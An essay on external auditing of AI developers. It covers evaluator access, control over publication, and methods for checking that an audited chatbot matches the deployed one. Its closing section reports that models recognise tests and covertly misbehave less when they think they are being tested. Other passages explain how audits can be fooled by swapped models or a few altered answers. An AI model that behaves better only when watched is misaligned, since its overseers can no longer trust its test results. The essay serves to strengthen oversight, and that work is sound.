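Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work, plus anything else they ask for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse. They also want assessments to run continuously, because a developer that sets the dates could pick a quiet month. If that isn't feasible, they suggest periodic assessments, with further visits after serious incidents.

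In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access". The programme OpenAI announced in November gives them less. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and Transluce, as a partner in the programme, has little reason to understate what it got. Apollo Research can speak freely only with pre-approved employees. Its evaluators have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

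A developer that chooses which employees talk to the evaluators is selecting the evidence, even when everyone tells the truth. Suppose 10 of the 100 people who worked on a model know about a serious problem. If evaluators pick 20 of the 100 at random for private interviews, they have about a 90% chance of meeting at least one of the ten. That chance falls to zero if a manager picks the 20 and avoids those ten.

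OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The first two points are true, but Altman's promise didn't depend on a standard. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026, writing as thezvi) welcomes the programme as valuable work that nobody forced OpenAI to do, but says it falls short of the promise. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wants to walk back. He has a grievance, but the published terms support him that the programme doesn't match the promise, though they don't establish OpenAI's motives.

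Anthropic went further and began giving a team from METR employee-like access, as it announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
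| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and pre-approved staff | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts |
| Main limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI can refuse on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property | OpenAI approves the evaluators and decides on further requests |
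| Main limits on publication | Narrowly defined redactions | Redactions, and limits on using what employees say | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

None of these arrangements would settle the dispute over the health chatbot. METR can't see Anthropic's customer data, which presumably includes users' conversations, and OpenAI's first assessments concern training and internal use. That priority is defensible after the Hugging Face attack, but it means a developer can host the most open embedded assessment in the industry without the public learning how often its chatbot harms users. An audit of conversations would need separate privacy terms. For example, doctors could read the conversations on the developer's premises after somebody has removed the names.

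Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Every audit should include this term. If the developer refuses a request, readers will know, so it is much harder for the developer to benefit from their doubt about whether any evidence exists.

### Who controls publication

A developer that can veto a report doesn't need to influence the audit itself. Suppose an audit finds a serious problem 80% of the time when one exists, and never reports a problem that isn't there. A clean report is then five times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one. If the developer can strike out three-quarters of the bad findings, an unsafe system gets a clean report 80% of the time, and a clean report is only 1.25 times as likely for a safe system. The veto also hurts a developer with a safe system, because readers who know about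 it have little reason to believe a clean report.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Yet two people told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict editorial control as late as October 5. Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by October 8. Anthropic replied that this account didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. The sources are anonymous, so the details of the negotiation are uncertain, but Reuters also saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

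A week later, Anthropic announced that it is developing three tiers of terms for evaluators. In the first, evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. In the second, evaluators get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The third, which METR is in, adds employee-like access.

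Anthropic justifies the first tier by saying that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work. That need justifies letting Anthropic comment on drafts and correct mistakes, but it doesn't require letting Anthropic block publication. Readers should treat a favourable first-tier report as selected evidence, since Anthropic could have withheld an unfavourable one. A developer that wants to keep the veto could at least announce every such review when it begins, so that outsiders would notice if no report appeared.

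The companies have a case for redaction. Evaluators who work inside a developer see information that rivals would pay for, and some may later work for a rival. Anthropic adds that some material could help malicious actors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. That delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, provided it has a fixed end. But if a chatbot recommends dangerous doses, users need a warning before the fix is ready.

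Some proposed protections for company secrets would weaken an audit. Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators have discussed having company staff watch embedded teams, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. An observer may stop leaks, but employees will be careful about what they say in front of one, so interviews should be exempt. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. The ban would also protect secrets, but it would make comparisons between developers harder and leave each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

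A trade secret can also be evidence of risk, as when a detail of how a company trains its model is both valuable to rivals and the reason the model deceives people. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer have a narrow right to redact sensitive information, that the evaluator keep editorial control and that the report include a statement on whether the redactions matter to its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* includes such a statement, as does the report on the Hugging Face attack. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement about what is important, but METR has more to lose from making a false statement than the developer has from quietly deleting information.

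When an audit checks a claim about how often a system does something, little in the report needs to be redacted, because the counts and definitions behind the rate don't show how the system works. A developer that wants to remove any of them is probably protecting its reputation.

OpenAI's terms leave two larger gaps. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, although the most capable models are often used internally for some time before release. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects OpenAI from a misunderstood remark, but it also lets the company keep an accurate one out of the report. Apollo may still say that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which reduces the damage. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's freedom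 to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement.

Readers can use that freedom only if reports include the details. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a standard reporting format in *Audit Cards*. It covers who the auditors were, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on how fully each covered these points, using a scale of 0 to 2. The average was 1.25 for what was evaluated, 0.35 for access, and 0.15 for selection, payment and conflicts of interest, where 17 of the 20 reports scored zero. Many of the reports were developers' accounts of their own models, with no outside auditor, and the scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the tests. Even so, readers of most of these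 reports could not have told whether anyone had steered the result.

An audit card wouldn't make a bad audit better, and it depends on the auditor filling it in honestly. But it takes very little effort and works for audits at any assurance level, embedded or not. Transluce has promised something similar for its OpenAI pilot, using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

The parties also need to agree in advance how to handle disputes. Charnock and colleagues propose sending serious unresolved concerns to the developer's board or a similar body, and to the government if that fails. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. That is better than appealing to the managers whose work is under examination, but the committee still belongs to the organization that controls OpenAI. ITPro's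 *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI cites the White House Accord as one reason for its programme, but the accord doesn't specify how such reviews should work.

Where there is no legal duty or outside referee, the auditor's main protection is the right to stop work and publicly explain why. The original contract has to include this right, because a developer that is already unhappy with the findings is unlikely to grant it later.

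## How to check that the tested system is the one people use

An honest, well-designed audit can still fail to describe the system people use. This happens when the developer submits a different version from the one it releases, when it changes the service after the test, or when the system behaves differently in what looks like a test.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example outside AI. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected official emissions tests and fully turned on the pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The laboratory readings were accurate, so better laboratory instruments would not have exposed the software.

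Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy the year before by putting portable instruments in three cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Two Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limit, but a BMW mostly stayed within it, which made it harder to blame hills and traffic for the Volkswagens' results.

Even a modest chance that the developer switched systems for the audit makes a pass much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a safe chatbot passes 95% of the time and an unsafe one 10% of the time, so the safe one is 9.5 times as likely to pass. If there is a 20% chance that the developer of an unsafe chatbot shows the auditors a safe version instead, that developer passes 27% of the time and the ratio falls to about 3.5.

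### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced the Maverick model on April 5, 2025, and praised its ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417" on Chatbot Arena, a voting site then called LMArena. That score put Maverick in second place. Anyone could download Maverick, but not the version that earned the score. Meta's own materials described that version as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

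A Meta spokesperson said that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was a chat-optimized version that "also performs well on LMArena". LMArena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized to please human voters. The Verge notes that Meta hadn't explicitly broken the site's rules.

LMArena then released more than 2,000 of the votes and added the public version to the site, according to its statement, which Willison (2025) reposted. The experimental version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, as The Decoder (2025) reported. The public version ended up below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A social media post reproduced in Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place. (Some of the fall may be luck running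 out, since Meta had tried 27 private entries before the release.)

Meta disclosed the switch, so this isn't a case of fabrication. But it did so in a sentence that used the score to promote the public model, and most readers would have assumed the score belonged to the model they could download.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports on the interview. LeCun was a senior insider, but he has also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may be repeating what colleagues told him. Meta denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on test questions, and the votes on Chatbot Arena are not evidence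 for or against it.

When Singh and colleagues studied the site in 2025, nothing guaranteed that a version on the leaderboard matched the one the public could use. The site's current policy (Arena, 2026) requires a developer that tests a model early to confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, the site removes the model until the site can retest it. The written confirmation makes a switch harder to excuse by pointing to fine print, but someone still has to detect it. That was easy with Maverick because Meta had published the model. With a closed system, outsiders can only compare answers.

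### Changes after the test

A developer can also test the right version and then replace it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers of language models change their models, safety policies and serving software without changing the address customers send requests to. A customer's software keeps running, so the customer gets no sign that a different system is now answering.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes software built to detect such changes. Every hour for more than four months, it sent a tiny request to 189 services from 10 providers and recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to possible next words. It identified 37 suspected changes on 29 of the services. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they couldn't share details, and Nebius AI added that it makes changes regularly. The changes are unconfirmed, and a shift in these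 probabilities may make no difference to safety. Still, if about 15% of services changed within months, an audit from last year may well describe a system that has since changed.

Most such changes probably have innocent explanations. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) mentions that a provider under heavy load may send some requests to a less busy variant of the model, though it may also substitute a cheaper model to save money. Either way, the user gets a different system from the one the auditors tested.

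### Comparing the answers

To tell whether two versions of a chatbot differ, an auditor has to collect many answers from each and test whether the two collections differ by more than chance would produce. Comparing single answers isn't enough, because the same version will often word its answer differently each time. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a test that compares the collections without access to the model's internals.

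Their statistic is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions. It needs a measure of similarity between two answers, and the one that worked best simply counts the positions at which both have the same token. Leaving aside scaling:

discrepancy = average similarity within sample A + average similarity within sample B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

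Suppose the tested health chatbot answers a question once with "call a doctor now" and once with "call a doctor today", which have the same word in three positions. The public one answers "take two more tablets" and "take two tablets now", which match in two. Pairing each tested answer with each public answer gives four pairs with only one match in total (the final "now"), an average of 0.25. The discrepancy is 3 + 2 − (2 × 0.25) = 4.5. If both samples came from the same version, the discrepancy would be about zero on average.

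To check whether a discrepancy of 4.5 is larger than chance would usually produce, the auditor can randomly split all the answers into two new groups, recalculate the discrepancy and repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a discrepancy of at least 4.5, the auditor reports a difference. Four answers are far too few, so a real test uses hundreds.

With an average of 10 answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations were watermarking (hidden statistical marks in the text) and storing the model's numbers less precisely to save money. The test was much weaker at detecting the mildest reductions in precision. When one model replaced another entirely, the test had 100% power, except between closely related Llama models, where its power was about 75%.

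Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the models Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested. Together AI's services passed every test, as did those of two competitors. The test software is public, so anyone can run the tests.

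For the health chatbot, the auditors would save the answers from the audit, then ask the public app the same questions each month from ordinary accounts. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 12 monthly tests is 46%. A 1% rate lowers that chance to 11%, but the tests would miss more real changes. The auditors could also repeat any test that shows a difference before they accuse anyone.

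A difference doesn't show that the public version is worse, or even that anyone swapped the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers can run the same model in different ways. It also considers providers that send only a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, which no single answer can reveal. Its method looks for individual answers that would be unusually surprising from the claimed model. Tests that allowed for the same range of honest set-ups had no power to detect, from 200 requests, that 10% were going to a substitute.

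*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied model equality testing to companies that resell access to well-known models, warns that passing the test doesn't certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the answers it sampled. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, model equality testing scored 0.67 at telling changed models from unchanged ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper's new method scored 0.92, but it works only where a provider reveals its models' probabilities.

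### Ordinary questions, surprise visits and logs

Auditors can detect a switched system by comparing answers only if the developer doesn't know which requests are theirs. They should therefore use ordinary accounts, word their questions as patients do, and spread them over days instead of sending thousands in an hour. They need the developer's written permission in advance, but not for each session.

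Unannounced tests matter because a developer can prepare for a test it knows is coming. If a developer ran a more careful version only during an announced two-week audit each year, a test on a random day would have a 96% chance of reaching the usual version.

Deployment logs allow a stronger check if the privacy terms let the auditors read them. The auditors draw a random sample of questions that users asked, put them to the tested version, and have doctors grade the new and logged answers without knowing which are which. Suppose that out of 3,000 questions about symptoms, the doctors find 30 dangerous answers from the tested version and 60 in the logs. If the two were equally safe, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 0.2% of the time. Differences between users can't explain the gap, because the questions are the same. The auditors should include the earlier messages in each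 conversation, or the tested version will be answering a different question.

### When the company knows the questions

A company that knows what auditors will ask can make those answers look better without changing anything else. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scams in its public ad library, then ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found. This removed those scams, but regulators could no longer tell from their searches how many others remained.

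Researchers have studied two versions of this problem. In the milder one, the answers given during the audit are genuine, but the company may change its system afterwards as long as it keeps those answers the same, because the auditors could catch a changed answer by asking again. How much the auditors can infer depends on how flexible the system is. Suppose they know that a bank's software approves everyone above some income and nobody below it. If it approves an applicant who earns $30,001 and refuses one who earns $30,000, they know how it must answer for every other applicant.

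If a system can produce any pattern of answers, auditors can't use some of its answers to infer the rest. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that no strategy for choosing questions then beats picking them at random. If the company has to preserve the system's answers to 3,000 questions out of a million, it could change the other 997,000, and the failure rate afterwards could be almost anything. The proof covers software that gives yes-or-no answers, but chatbots are at least as flexible, so the conclusion very probably holds for them too. An audit of such a system is evidence about the version tested, and auditors have to ask new questions to learn about later versions.

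In the harsher version, the company may falsify the audit answers themselves. The 2026 paper measures this with a fairness test, which compares how often software approves people from two groups. The smallest number of answers a company must change in order to pass is:

changes needed = (true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group in the audit

With 400 questions split equally between the groups, hiding an excess gap of one percentage point takes only 0.01 × 200 = 2 changes. The auditors can defend themselves with check questions, to which they already know the system's real answer, perhaps because they asked the public version. If the company changes m of n answers and fails to recognize a check question with probability q, then k check questions catch it with probability:

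1 − (1 − q × m ÷ n)^k

For two changes in 400, five check questions and a q of 0.8, that is just 2%.

The paper proposes hiding from the company which questions count. The company answers a larger set, say 2,000 questions, and locks in the answers. The auditors then fetch 400 of them through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that lets someone look up entries in a database without its owner learning which ones. A company that changes answers in order to pass now has to do so throughout the whole set. By the paper's formula, it needs about 220 changes for a 95% chance of passing, which raises its chance of being detected from 2% to about 37%.

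That comparison overstates the method's benefit because the formula gives a number of changes that is certain to be enough, which can be more than the smallest sufficient number. A standard approximation puts the smallest number nearer 85 and the chance of detection nearer 16%. This is still a clear improvement, and each retrieval from a one-gigabyte database takes only about a tenth of a second. But the company knows that all 2,000 questions belong to an audit and could treat them differently from real traffic, so the auditors still need check questions.

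Check questions matter even more when failures are rare. If the health chatbot gives dangerous answers to 3 of 3,000 audit questions, a dishonest developer has to change only those three answers, and 50 check questions chosen at random would catch it less than 5% of the time. The auditors are much more likely to catch it with questions that have already drawn dangerous answers from the public version. The campaign group has some of these, and any that it hasn't published are especially useful. If the public chatbot keeps failing on them while the audited one never does, they are probably different systems.

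### Commitments and proofs

Cryptography can tie the audit to one system. The developer first gives the auditors a fingerprint of the model, made with the same kind of hash function that protects a log from later edits. This commits the developer to that model, because they can't later present a different one with the same fingerprint. The fingerprint should also cover the hidden instructions and settings, since changing those can change the answers as much as changing the model.

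A commitment doesn't show that a given answer came from that model. For this the developer can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditors that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Here the secret is the model, and the statement has two parts:

fingerprint = hash of (model)

answer = output of (model, question)

The proof shows that the developer holds a single model for which both are true. Because chatbots choose their words partly at random, the developer has to commit to the random numbers as well. The auditors never see the model, so the developer can't refuse on the grounds that it is a trade secret.

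These proofs currently take too long to produce for every answer that users receive. Gao and colleagues cite a system from 2022 that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model with 68 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. By 2024, a system called zkLLM could prove a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters, almost 200 times as many, in under 15 minutes. At that speed, proving 3,000 audit answers would take one machine about a month, and the most advanced models are much larger.

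Proving a random sample of answers is more realistic. The developer would commit to all its answers, and the auditors would then choose at random which ones it has to prove. If 1% of the answers came from another model, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those answers. Secure hardware can also certify what software it is running, but this requires trusting the manufacturer.

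A valid proof doesn't show that the test was a good one. A developer could validly prove that its committed model answered 3,000 questions without a dangerous answer, even if every question was about opening hours. The proof also doesn't show how the developer arrived at that model. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) considers a developer that trains many models and presents the one that looks best. Even auditors who retrain the model from the developer's code and data will get the same model and see nothing wrong. They could detect the choice only if the developer had registered its search for a model in advance.

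### Systems that recognize tests

None of these checks is enough if the tested model is the same as the public one but behaves better when it appears to be under test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to do this, but a language model can learn to do it in training without anyone intending it.

Measurements from 2025 showed that models could often recognize tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* asked models to sort 1,000 transcripts into tests and real use. On the same scale from guessing to perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Later that year, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported evidence that recognizing a test changes what models do. Models covertly misbehaved less often when their reasoning treated the situation as a test. By February 2026, this effect prevented Apollo from drawing any meaningful conclusion from its tests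 of Claude Opus 4.6.

A model's ability to recognize tests can greatly lower its measured rate of misbehavior. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80% of the test conversations, the measured rate will be 0.2%, a fifth of the true one. Removing the transcripts in which the model mentions being tested helps only partly, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

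Redwood Research argued in 2026 that alignment assessments are less reliable than developers say. The developers accept part of this. OpenAI helped produce the evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test, and Anthropic reported Apollo's difficulty in its own system card. Both still publish results from such tests to support their releases. Bad results still count in full, but Redwood has the stronger case on clean ones, because a reader who doesn't know how often the model recognized the tests can't tell a rate of 0.2% from one of 1%.

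Test recognition is a smaller problem for the health chatbot than for AI agents. The 2025 study found that tests are harder to recognize in conversations than in agent tasks, and the chatbot's auditors can use questions that real patients typed. A test of whether an agent would sabotage its developer needs an opportunity for sabotage. Such opportunities are rare in ordinary logs, so testers usually have to invent one and make it convincing.
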